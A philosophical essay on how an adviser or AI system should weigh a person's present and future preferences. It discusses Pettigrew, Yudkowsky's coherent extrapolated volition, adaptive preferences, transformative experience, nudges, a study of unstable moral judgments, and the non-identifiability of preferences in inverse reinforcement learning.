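In Pettigrew's example, Effie is twenty and is deciding whether to join the army. She is equally confident in two candidate utility functions. One gives life as a soldier 9, the other gives it 1, and both give civilian life 5. A soldier's life is therefore also worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to her. By thirty, she will be 90% confident in one of the functions, but she can't yet tell which. She will then value a soldier's life at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, so the value she expects to give it is 5, the same as her present value. Effie doesn't have to choose between her present and future selves, because her present values already reflect what she may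 think later. If she could put off the decision until she was thirty, her expected value would rise to (8.2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6.6, because she would enlist only if she had come to favour it.

Effie satisfies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that a person's present confidence in something should equal the average of her possible later levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each is. Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity, violates it. He knows he will become confident that charity is the less valuable use of the money, but he doesn't believe that now. Pettigrew compares him to someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space. That person has no reason to believe it now. We might therefore restrict the principle to later opinions that are rational and rationally reached.

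Pettigrew thinks even this is too strong. Suppose the evidence about a possible stock market crash permits any level of confidence between 44% and 47%. Suppose also that someone is 45% confident and knows she will drift to 46% over the next two hours without learning anything. She may reasonably stay at 45% for now. Fernando's partner, Franklin, is in a similar position. He prefers giving to health charities over educational ones, knows his preference will reverse, and regards both views as reasonable.

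How far to defer to a later self therefore depends on how reliable her opinion is as evidence. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people each judge whether a hypothesis is true. Nine are always right and one is always wrong, but nobody can predict which one. You judge that the hypothesis is true, so you should be 90% confident. You then ask one of the others at random, and she disagrees. There was a 90% chance that you were in the majority and a one in nine chance that you would then pick the dissenter, which makes 10% overall. There was also a 10% chance that you were the dissenter, in which case everyone else would disagree with you. The two explanations are equally likely, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If she had agreed with you, you could have been certain. Pettigrew points out that the nine others could be your future selves.

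An objectivist would advise Aneri to treat the officer's values as evidence, revise her own accordingly, and act on the result. The officer could not complain of unfairness, because both selves were trying to discover the same thing. Pettigrew calls this solution beguiling but rejects it because it requires too many objective facts. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the objectivist also needs a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much. If there is no such fact, the officer's values are not evidence of it, and Aneri must go back to weighing them against her own.

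### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed such a standard for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on the wishes they would share under those conditions.

In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants. The AI would have to predict how Fred's character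 would change, as well as how more information would affect him.

Yudkowsky describes three ways such a prediction can be doubtful. Spread is unpredictability in the result. Muddle is conflict within a person's wishes, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. This has the same structure as the marriage case. Distance is how hard it is to explain the result to the person as he is now.

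Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If the predictions are too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling our lives with it, but probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Applied to one person, this approach might keep Aneri out of a job that all her extrapolated selves would regret, but it wouldn't help her choose between conservation and the police, which is the choice she wanted help with.

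Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a website about AI alignment, illustrates the same policy with pizza. Nearly all better-informed people would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. If an extrapolation method produced no agreement even about survival, the designers should suspect the method. This check is sensible, but it requires the designers to know some of the answers already.

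The order in which the AI makes its improvements can change the result. In Yudkowsky's scheme, it checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it works out what his extrapolated self would choose. Suppose Aneri wishes she cared less about self-direction because she thinks it makes her a difficult colleague, but her colleagues value it. If the AI first models her as knowing this, she no longer wishes to change and keeps her desire for self-direction. If it first removes the desires she wishes she lacked, she loses that desire. When she then learns the truth, she may see that the desire was useful without wanting self-direction for its own sake again. She might choose conservation if she is informed first, and the police if the desire is removed first.

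The result can also depend on where the extrapolation stops. Aneri might choose conservation after a year's reflection, the police after ten years, and conservation again after a hundred. When one person is helping another, Yudkowsky would usually stop early and accept a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard the argument. He allows an AI to extrapolate further. Sobel had warned that an ideal adviser might find the actual person's life so limited compared with its own that it would recommend death. A reader commenting on Arbital suggested giving the ideal self only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would regard her as misinformed rather than hopeless, though someone would still have to decide how much time is enough.

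Yudkowsky didn't expect the programmers to get such details right at the first attempt. The initial procedure would work out which procedure people would prefer, and that one could then replace it. But he acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each self-consistent. If so, the self-consistency of the final definition wouldn't show that the programmers had started in the right place. Rosati suggested in 1996 that the conditions for idealizing a person should be ones that the person would accept as authoritative when reflecting in ordinary circumstances. This provides a starting point, but what a person accepts in ordinary circumstances can also change.

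Supporters of the proposal argue that people can agree on a procedure before they know its results. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to let experiments decide. The analogy is imperfect because an electron has a definite mass, while people's extrapolated wishes may have no single answer to converge on. People must also agree on whose wishes to extrapolate. The proposal gives equal weight to everyone now alive. A reader objected that others could just as well argue for including everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. The reader added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators involved, and so might not prevent conflict.

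In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a method Nick Bostrom proposed for combining conflicting wishes. Representatives of the different views bargain, and if they can't agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and this would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1, everyone else's expected utility if bargaining failed would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to harm them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random choice of dictator, and added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement coherent extrapolated volition anyway.

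## When a change of preference should count

Anyone who idealizes a person's preferences, as Yudkowsky's AI would, must distinguish changes that improve them from changes that merely replace them. An adviser faces the same problem when a real person's preferences are about to change through learning, resignation or manipulation.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a restricted set of options. The fox no longer suffers from wanting what he can't have, but it would be odd to conclude that he loses nothing if we keep the grapes from him. Elster thought this was a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants, because the lack of an option may have caused someone not to want it.

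Elster contrasted the fox with people who learn. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the country, won't change her mind merely because a city flat becomes available. The fox might well want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch. Elster also contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. They know what they are doing, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing. We could test whether Aneri had merely adapted to police work by offering her the conservation job again after ten years. If she accepted eagerly, she probably had. If she declined, we would learn less, because an adaptation that has lasted ten years may be permanent.

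Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), used the idea to criticise governments that rely on what people say they want. She described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum also described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until they learned otherwise from a government programme. She concluded that governments should secure certain capabilities, such as bodily health, for everyone, whether or not people currently want them. Elster had asked how a preference came about, but Nussbaum's answer depends more on what the person has adapted to.

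If we average a person's utilities over time, as Pettigrew proposes, adapting to one's circumstances can score higher than changing them. Pettigrew considers someone who can either campaign against an oppressive society or learn to approve of it. Suppose she has three selves with equal weight. A successful campaign would give her a life that each of them values at 4. If she does nothing, the first two selves will value her life at 2, but the third will have absorbed the society's values and will value it at 9. Doing nothing averages about 4.3, so by this method she should not campaign. Pettigrew finds this intolerable and suggests giving no weight to selves with morally impermissible values. That solves the problem for oppression but not for the fox, because there is nothing morally impermissible about its opinion of grapes.

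In a 2009 article, Donald Bruckner argued that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose injury ends her career may come to love coaching, and few people would tell her that this love doesn't count. Bruckner proposed using the person's own appraisal to separate good adaptations from bad ones. This works for the runner, who can compare the two lives and explain what she likes about coaching, but it is less reliable for Jayamma, whose idea of what she could reasonably expect had probably adapted along with her preferences.

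Elizabeth Barnes raised a different objection in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are and would not choose to be without their disabilities. Others often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes replies that nearly everyone's preferences adapt to their body, and that we don't dismiss a woman's satisfaction with being a woman on those grounds. People who dismiss only disabled people's satisfaction must already assume that disability is bad, when the testimony was supposed to help us decide whether it is.

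Barnes argues convincingly that adaptation alone doesn't show a preference is mistaken. This doesn't mean every adapted preference is sound, since we have evidence beyond people's own opinions that malnutrition harms them. People who adapt to a condition may also still notice its drawbacks, like the colostomy patients who reported ordinary moods but would have given up some of their remaining life to be rid of the colostomy.

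### Not knowing and being changed

People usually develop adapted preferences in circumstances they didn't choose. L. A. Paul is interested in changes that people choose without being able to foresee what they will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such experiences transform people in two ways. Someone is epistemically transformed when she learns what an experience is like and could have learned this only by having it. She is personally transformed when the experience changes her core preferences or goals.

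Learning what an experience is like and having one's values changed by it can occur separately. A first taste of durian teaches someone what the fruit is like, but it probably won't change what she wants from life. Aneri might know police work thoroughly from growing up with police officers and still expect it to change her values. *Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014) describes an imaginary case that combines the two. You have one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all done it and tell you it is amazing. You can't imagine what it is like, and you can't tell whether they are praising something you would now recognise as good or merely expressing their new tastes.

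Calculating expected utility requires a utility for every outcome, which seems impossible to supply if you don't know what one of the outcomes is like. Pettigrew answers that you can treat your own utility as another thing you are uncertain about. Suppose Aneri can't imagine what undercover work is like, but 60% of people like her come to value it at 10 and the others at 2. Its expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Paul objects that someone who decides this way isn't choosing authentically, because she relies on facts about other people instead of her own understanding of her future. Sarah Moss doubts that such figures give Aneri the knowledge she needs, since Aneri might be an exception.

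Paul suggests that people can instead choose an experience for what it will reveal to them, including who they will become. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes her as writing that even choices that reduce well-being "are not without revelation". A person may reasonably value such discoveries. But every new experience reveals something, so someone choosing between two of them still needs to compare what each would reveal.

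Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. Harman adds that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others say about their value. Testimony does seem able to make up for inexperience, since we rely on it for many things we haven't experienced. But neither testimony nor Pettigrew's calculation settles which preferences to use when an experience changes them. If doing undercover work were certain to raise the value Aneri places on it from 2 to 10, she would have no uncertainty to average over, but she would still have two values to choose between. Harman also considers the objection that parents who testify to the value of parenthood may be reporting how glad they are that their children exist.

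### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often use the prospect of being glad as a reason to act. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works on the paper, so she concludes that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever her mood. We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

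1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer having made it, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, and I will be in at least as good a position to judge it then, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The word "reasonable" in the first premise excludes cases where someone is glad about a choice without good grounds. For example, a drug might warp someone's perceptions so that she makes terrible choices and is delighted with them, or an explorer might find misleading evidence that convinces him his expensive journey was worthwhile.

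Harman's main counterexample involves no such mistake. A fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad he exists. She may later recognise that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, but still not wish she had, because she would then have had a different child. Harman thinks this preference would be entirely reasonable. The first premise is therefore true, but the girl should still wait.

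The second premise is false because her later preference will be reasonable only because of a love that she doesn't have yet. Harman contrasts this with belief. Beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so it makes some sense to adopt now the belief that a well-informed later self will hold. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that does change. Harman doesn't dispute the fourth step, which is acceptable if the preference in step 3 takes everything relevant into account.

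A simpler objection to the argument is that if the girl waits and has a different child at twenty-five, she will be glad of that too, so the same reasoning supports both having a baby now and waiting. Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that either choice is reasonable, because the girl can already see that having a baby now would be unreasonable.

Harman applies the same analysis to parents who are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, his deafness will shape his character and friendships, and they will love the person he becomes and reasonably not wish him different. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because deafness limits a person's possibilities more than it adds to them. Barnes would dispute that claim. But even if Barnes is right, the second premise can be false, because the parents' future love for a deaf adult is no reason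 to refuse the implant now.

Pettigrew uses another case, partly because he disagrees with Harman about disability. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and prefer having had that child to having had the other. Suppose she now values becoming pregnant immediately at 2 and waiting at 8, but once she is a mother she will value whichever option she chose at 10. If her present and future values get equal weight, becoming pregnant now averages 6 and waiting averages 9, so she should wait.

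This gives the right answer, but for a reason that seems too weak. If looking after a child with a tragic prognosis would create a stronger bond, so that Deborah would value that outcome at 20, the average for that outcome would rise to 11, and by this reasoning she should become pregnant now. Pettigrew could reply that she should give less weight to a later self whose values are so far from her present ones. Harman's explanation doesn't need this adjustment, because Deborah doesn't have the bond yet, however strong it would be.

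Pettigrew identifies a further mistake in this kind of reasoning, which affects even the harmless examples. Suppose I can read a bleak book or a frothy one. After the bleak book, I will value having read it at 3 and having read the frothy one at 2. After the frothy book, I will value having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 6. I will be glad of my choice either way, but in much better spirits after the frothy book. The comparison that matters is between 9 and 3, but when I ask "Will I be glad I did it?" I compare only 3 with 2, or 9 with 6.

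### Nudges that change the judge

Governments face a version of this problem when they use nudges to improve people's choices. A nudge is a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to choose one of them without forbidding or greatly penalising the others. A cafeteria might list its healthier dishes first, for example. In 2008 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) acknowledges in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* that this leaves open whether to rely on people's judgments before or after the nudge, and what to do if the nudge changes their preferences.

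In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) interprets the test as imagining that we ask people what they think of the nudge afterwards, once they have all the relevant evidence and no longer reason badly. This makes sense for nudges about lunch, because people generally want to be healthy both before and after they eat. But suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. He will come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but partly because the nudge changed his preferences. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people may be happy with whatever they choose. They think comparing the person's welfare in each life might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such lives can be compared.

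An obvious repair is to require that the person approve of the nudge both before and after it. Pettigrew rejects this because of a case like Bykvist's marriage example. A man values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He would approve of the nudge at both times, but it would take him from a life he values highly to one he hardly values.

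Pettigrew's replacement still evaluates the nudge at both dates, but it uses the weighted average of the man's utilities over time instead of the values he has at that moment. A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after. Suppose the man always gives his current self three-quarters of the weight. In the case just described, parenthood averages 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 before the decision and childlessness averages 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

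The man who would be glad he adopted has these values:

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

Before the decision, parenthood averages 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for childlessness. If he adopts, his new self gets three-quarters of the weight and the average rises to 98, so the nudge passes at both dates. Pettigrew introduced this case as one in which the original test went wrong by approving a nudge that seemed illegitimate, but his own test approves it too. His test has the advantage of giving the man's earlier values some influence, but with these numbers that influence is slight, since the nudge passes beforehand as long as the future parent gets more than one-thirtieth of the weight.

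The replacement also doesn't account for how the change comes about. Suppose the government nudges the man towards a weekend retreat run by a sect whose methods make everyone who attends value life in the sect at 128. If he initially values that life at 8, the calculation is the same as before. He could give his converted self almost no weight, but he would need a reason, and Pettigrew's exception for morally abhorrent values doesn't apply to a harmless sect.

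Finally, officials would have to know the weights. Pettigrew suggests estimating them from what people say and how they have chosen in the past, but he recognises that many people have never decided how much their future selves should matter. The problem already arises with pensions. Someone who pays in £140 a month might do better by paying £200, but only if he gives his retired self enough weight. If he has no settled view about that, officials who nudge him can't claim to be following his own judgment.

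### One change with three causes

We can compare the criteria by applying them to three stories about Aneri. In each, she joins the police and comes to value conformity for its own sake, and her final preferences are exactly the same in all three. In the first, she sees colleagues improvise and hurt people, thinks about it for months, and changes her mind about what kind of officer she admires. In the second, her instructors deprive her of sleep and mock her whenever she shows initiative, until she stops wanting to show any. In the third, somebody drugs her coffee, and the drug permanently changes her values.

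Suppose that before training she was willing to let experience change her mind, but would have refused to let anyone wear her down or drug her, and that she already wished she cared less about self-direction. Afterwards she is pleased with her values in all three stories.

| Criterion | She reflects on what she sees | Instructors wear her down | Somebody drugs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves beforehand | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
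| She approves afterwards | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The process is under her control | Counts | Mostly doesn't | Doesn't count |
| She wanted to have these preferences | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Approval beforehand seems to sort the stories correctly, but only because of what we assumed about her. If she had been desperate to fit in, she might have asked for the drug. The criterion can also exclude good changes. Someone who thinks poetry is a waste of time may wrongly refuse to let a teacher change her mind about it.

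We can't tell the stories apart by asking only whether she likes her new values afterwards. We could ask instead whether she is glad about how she acquired them, as Pettigrew suggests asking people whether they are glad that somebody nudged them and not only whether they like the result. An officer who values conformity might still be furious about the drug, but a more thorough drug would remove the fury too.

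Second-order preferences, such as Aneri's wish to care less about self-direction, can change along with the rest of her preferences. Pettigrew also asks why they should have priority. If Aneri loves self-direction and wishes she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. Wanting a result also doesn't mean accepting every way of producing it, as the table suggests; for example, someone who wishes she were thinner hasn't consented to having her food stolen.

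That leaves the process by which preferences change. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one: Values are malleable*, argues that people do change their values and don't merely discover ones they already had. They may replace a value, add a new one, or refine an old one, as when someone who thought honesty only ruled out saying false things comes to think it rules out other forms of deception too. Ammann cites the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes how people work towards valuing something before they can fully appreciate it. For example, someone who suspects there is more to jazz than he can hear might go to concerts until he hears it. Callard considers this process rational, even though his reasons are incomplete when he starts.

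Ammann then argues that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. The man who sets out to appreciate jazz meets this condition, but a woman does not if a cult used drugs and psychological pressure to teach her to love jazz, although she may love it just as much. Someone who came to love it because a recommender system kept playing him videos is somewhere in between. The criterion doesn't require us to decide whether loving jazz is good. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract that makes the same case, adds that developers must keep AI systems from blocking legitimate changes as well as causing illegitimate ones.

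Ammann's criterion handles the three stories better than the others because its answers don't depend on what Aneri happens to want before or after. But control is a poor guide to some changes that most people would accept. A bereaved person may come to care more about her family without choosing to or being able to stop it. New parents can't reverse how parenthood changes them, and young children control very little of their moral education. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and intends to test it on parenting and education. Perhaps the test in these cases should be whether the person can still think about the change and reject it if she finds reasons to. Aneri can do that in the first story, but probably not in the second, when she is exhausted and afraid of ridicule.

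Even a correct account of legitimacy would not settle how much the new preferences should count. In the first story nothing is wrong with the change, but conservation is still better by Aneri's old values and police work by her new ones. An illegitimate origin also does not mean that we should ignore a preference forever. Someone deciding whether to drug Aneri should not count her later satisfaction as a reason to do it. But ten years later she is an officer who likes order and would be miserable without it, and sending her to the conservation job to undo the wrong would probably harm her again.

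### Unstable judgments about kidneys

AI developers who train systems on people's judgments need to recognise such changes in data that usually record only what people chose. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how much people's moral judgments vary over a few days. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three of five sessions, held over up to two weeks.

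Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new random order each time so that people would be less likely to recognise them. On average, people's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. People were more consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient than when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

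The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time separating the sessions). This suggests that the way people decided drifted slightly over time.

People with unstable preferences were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures and compared the 153 who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models with the 147 who were stable in both. Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's choices together, had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the individual networks for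 everyone. For three of the four training sessions, the individual networks' error rate for the unstable group also rose as more questions passed since training.

Under the standard model that Keswani and colleagues use to measure difficulty, a person whose values stayed fixed for the whole fortnight would still change her answer more often in difficult comparisons. In this model, she chooses partly at random, and the closer her ratings of two patients are, the more her choice depends on chance. If she rates them equally, she picks each half the time. If she rates one 3 units higher, she picks that patient about 95% of the time. The greater instability in difficult comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for their claim that the instability isn't just random noise.

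The measure of instability also can't distinguish a change of mind from indecision. Suppose one person sees a comparison ten times and chooses patient A five times, then reconsiders and chooses patient B five times. Another person alternates between A and B throughout. Both give their most common answer half the time, so both get the same score. The order of the answers would distinguish them, but it wouldn't show why the first person changed her mind.

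Some participants, for example, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and looking for a quick way through 60 questions, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The researchers recognise that both explanations fit the data, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but a tired person can give a sensible reason for a shortcut and may well believe it. The researchers also note that the participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a few days, so the results may not apply to doctors or to slower changes.

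## Kinds of indeterminacy and what can still be ranked

The answers in the kidney study couldn't show whether some participants had worked out what mattered to them or were just tired. A person's utility is indeterminate in this sense when her behaviour fits more than one set of preferences. People also use "indeterminate" for three other problems, and a solution to one problem may not help with the others.

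| What is indeterminate | What would remove the indeterminacy |
|---|---|
| Which preferences explain her behaviour | Assumptions about how she turns preferences into behaviour, sometimes with evidence from new situations |
| The scale of her utility function | A choice of zero and unit, and a judgement about relative strength if she has several functions |
| Which quantity "well-being" refers to | An agreed definition |
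| Which of several admissible utility functions to use | A reason or a decision to give one of them priority, or to weight them |

### Behaviour that fits many preferences

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. To do this, they must assume something about how well people pursue what they want, and most assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour her planner, which includes her skills, biases and mistakes. They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person values.

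Suppose Aneri chooses conservation. She may prefer it and choose well. She may also prefer police work and always do what is worst by her own preferences, have no preferences and act out of habit, or value nothing except doing exactly what she does. We could watch her for years without ruling out any of these explanations, since each can explain whatever she does next.

This ignorance could harm Aneri. Suppose one job is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and her adviser doesn't know which is which. If he picks the wrong one, she loses 2 compared with the better job, and if he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the adviser follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

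Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but this preference doesn't favour the sensible explanation of Aneri's choice, because the odd ones can be simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation. Once a program can reproduce Aneri's behaviour, a short extra instruction is enough to add that she values nothing, or that she values doing exactly what she does. A sensible explanation needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways her when she prices chocolate, and whether to call that a bias.

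It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and the case for it is inconclusive. The shortest program that reproduces Aneri's behaviour might work by representing her real preferences and biases, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as short as any. The argument also seems to undermine physics, where someone could propose that the only law of nature is that everything happens as it does. But neither objection rules out the explanation that Aneri wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always chooses the option she likes least. This explanation is hardly longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses her preferences and her way of choosing. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that physicists can accept two theories that make identical predictions, since they can use either to predict. An adviser has to choose between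 the explanations of Aneri's behaviour, because serving her preferences and serving their opposites require opposite actions.

We need a normative assumption to exclude the opposite preferences. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply it. For example, we might assume that when someone calmly says she made a mistake, she probably did. People must already share some assumptions like this, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A follow-up, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, adds that a simple assumption may be enough to single out a complicated reward function.

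Most researchers begin with a particular model of how people choose, but even then a lot of ambiguity can remain. Suppose Aneri picks conservation 80% of the time, and we assume that her probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Rewards equal to the logarithms of her choice probabilities, about −0.22 and −1.61, then fit her choices perfectly. The same method works for any behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but the resulting rewards may fail to predict her choices in new circumstances. If the model of how she chooses is right, observing her in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant.

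People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone trying different genres of film. If we assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, we can learn which option is best for her but not how much better it is. If her choices settle into a known pattern in which better options are more likely, we can also estimate the size of the differences. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), we can't detect some biases by passive observation, because a biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled environment.

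Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as showing that learning preferences and biases together from one stream of data always allows degenerate solutions. They think researchers can reduce both ambiguity and inaccuracies in their models of behaviour, but can't realistically eliminate either except perhaps in very narrow domains.

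Even if they could, Aneri's adviser might learn both of her utility functions exactly and still not know which to use.

### An arbitrary scale and an unclear word

Armstrong and Mindermann regard the arbitrary zero and unit of a reward function as harmless. They are right about a single function, because we can choose its scale by convention. With two functions, one for each self, we also need a judgement about how strongly each self cares, such as Pettigrew's matching intervals.

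The word "well-being" may be indeterminate too, as Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves compares the question of what it means to asking whether a cubic package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if the phrase means twice as wide, but if it means twice the volume, a doorway about 1.26 times as wide is enough. Ordinary usage determines which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means.

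John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism by showing that, on certain assumptions, overall good is a sum of the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities might not measure well-being. Suppose three possible lives have utilities of 0, 0.25 and 1. A scale of well-being could rank the lives in the same order but give them 0, 0.5 and 1. On the utility scale, the gain from the middle life to the best is three times the gain from the worst to the middle, but on the well-being scale the two gains are equal.

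Sen thought people could judge the size of such gains by introspection. Greaves replies that claiming to grasp a quantity intuitively doesn't guarantee that the word for it has a definite meaning, and tentatively concludes that, at least before the 1940s, "well-being" didn't refer to a single scale. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to stipulate one, as physicists did with "mass" after relativity revealed two quantities that Newton's followers might have meant.

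A stipulation of this kind wouldn't help Aneri much. Greaves assumes that the candidate scales give the same ranking of which lives are better for a person and differ only in how much better, but Aneri's two functions differ on which job is better. We could define "well-being" as the satisfaction of her present preferences, but she could still ask why that quantity should guide her choice of career.

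### When no function is the correct one

A utility function is admissible if an adviser has no good reason to exclude it. Aneri's present function seems admissible because she holds it when she decides, and her later function because she will hold it when she lives with the result. If nothing makes either the correct one, her utility is indeterminate even though the adviser knows every fact about her.

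This indeterminacy is different from ignorance of a hidden fact, because Aneri's adviser has no further facts to look up. A doctor who doesn't know which of two infections a patient has, by contrast, can order a test. Effie, who thought there was one correct utility function but wasn't sure which, could hope to learn more by waiting.

Suppose Aneri is choosing between a conservation post, A, the same post with a shorter commute, A+, and a police post, B. Her two admissible functions are:

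| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present function | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Later function | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The adviser might treat this as uncertainty anyway and give each function a probability of one half. A+ then averages 5.5, B averages 5 and A averages 4.5, so he recommends A+. But if neither function is correct, there is no correct function to be uncertain about, so these probabilities are just weights, and he has to justify them. A+ beats B only if the present function gets more than a third of the weight.

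He also needs to put the functions on a common scale, since tripling the later one would put B ahead by 10 to 9.5. If one of the functions were correct, he could at least use evidence to decide how confident to be in each, but he would still have to compare their scales.

### What every admissible function agrees on

The adviser can avoid both weights and a common scale by using a unanimity rule:

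x is better than y if U(x) > U(y) for every admissible function U

Rescaling a function never changes which of two options gets the higher number, so the rule gives the same results on any scale. By this rule, A+ is better than A, because 7 is more than 6 and 4 is more than 3. Neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. The adviser therefore has a partial ranking, which can still be useful. If someone offered Aneri a fourth job worth 2 by her present function and 1 by her later one, he could tell her to turn it down.

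Greaves describes a similar treatment of unclear words, in which a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation. For example, a cube that is wider than another also has a larger area and volume, so it is bigger on all three interpretations. Adding a function to the admissible set can remove rankings but never create one, and if we admitted every logically possible function, the rule would rank nothing. The adviser must therefore still decide which functions to admit, including whether to exclude the values that somebody's drug would give Aneri.

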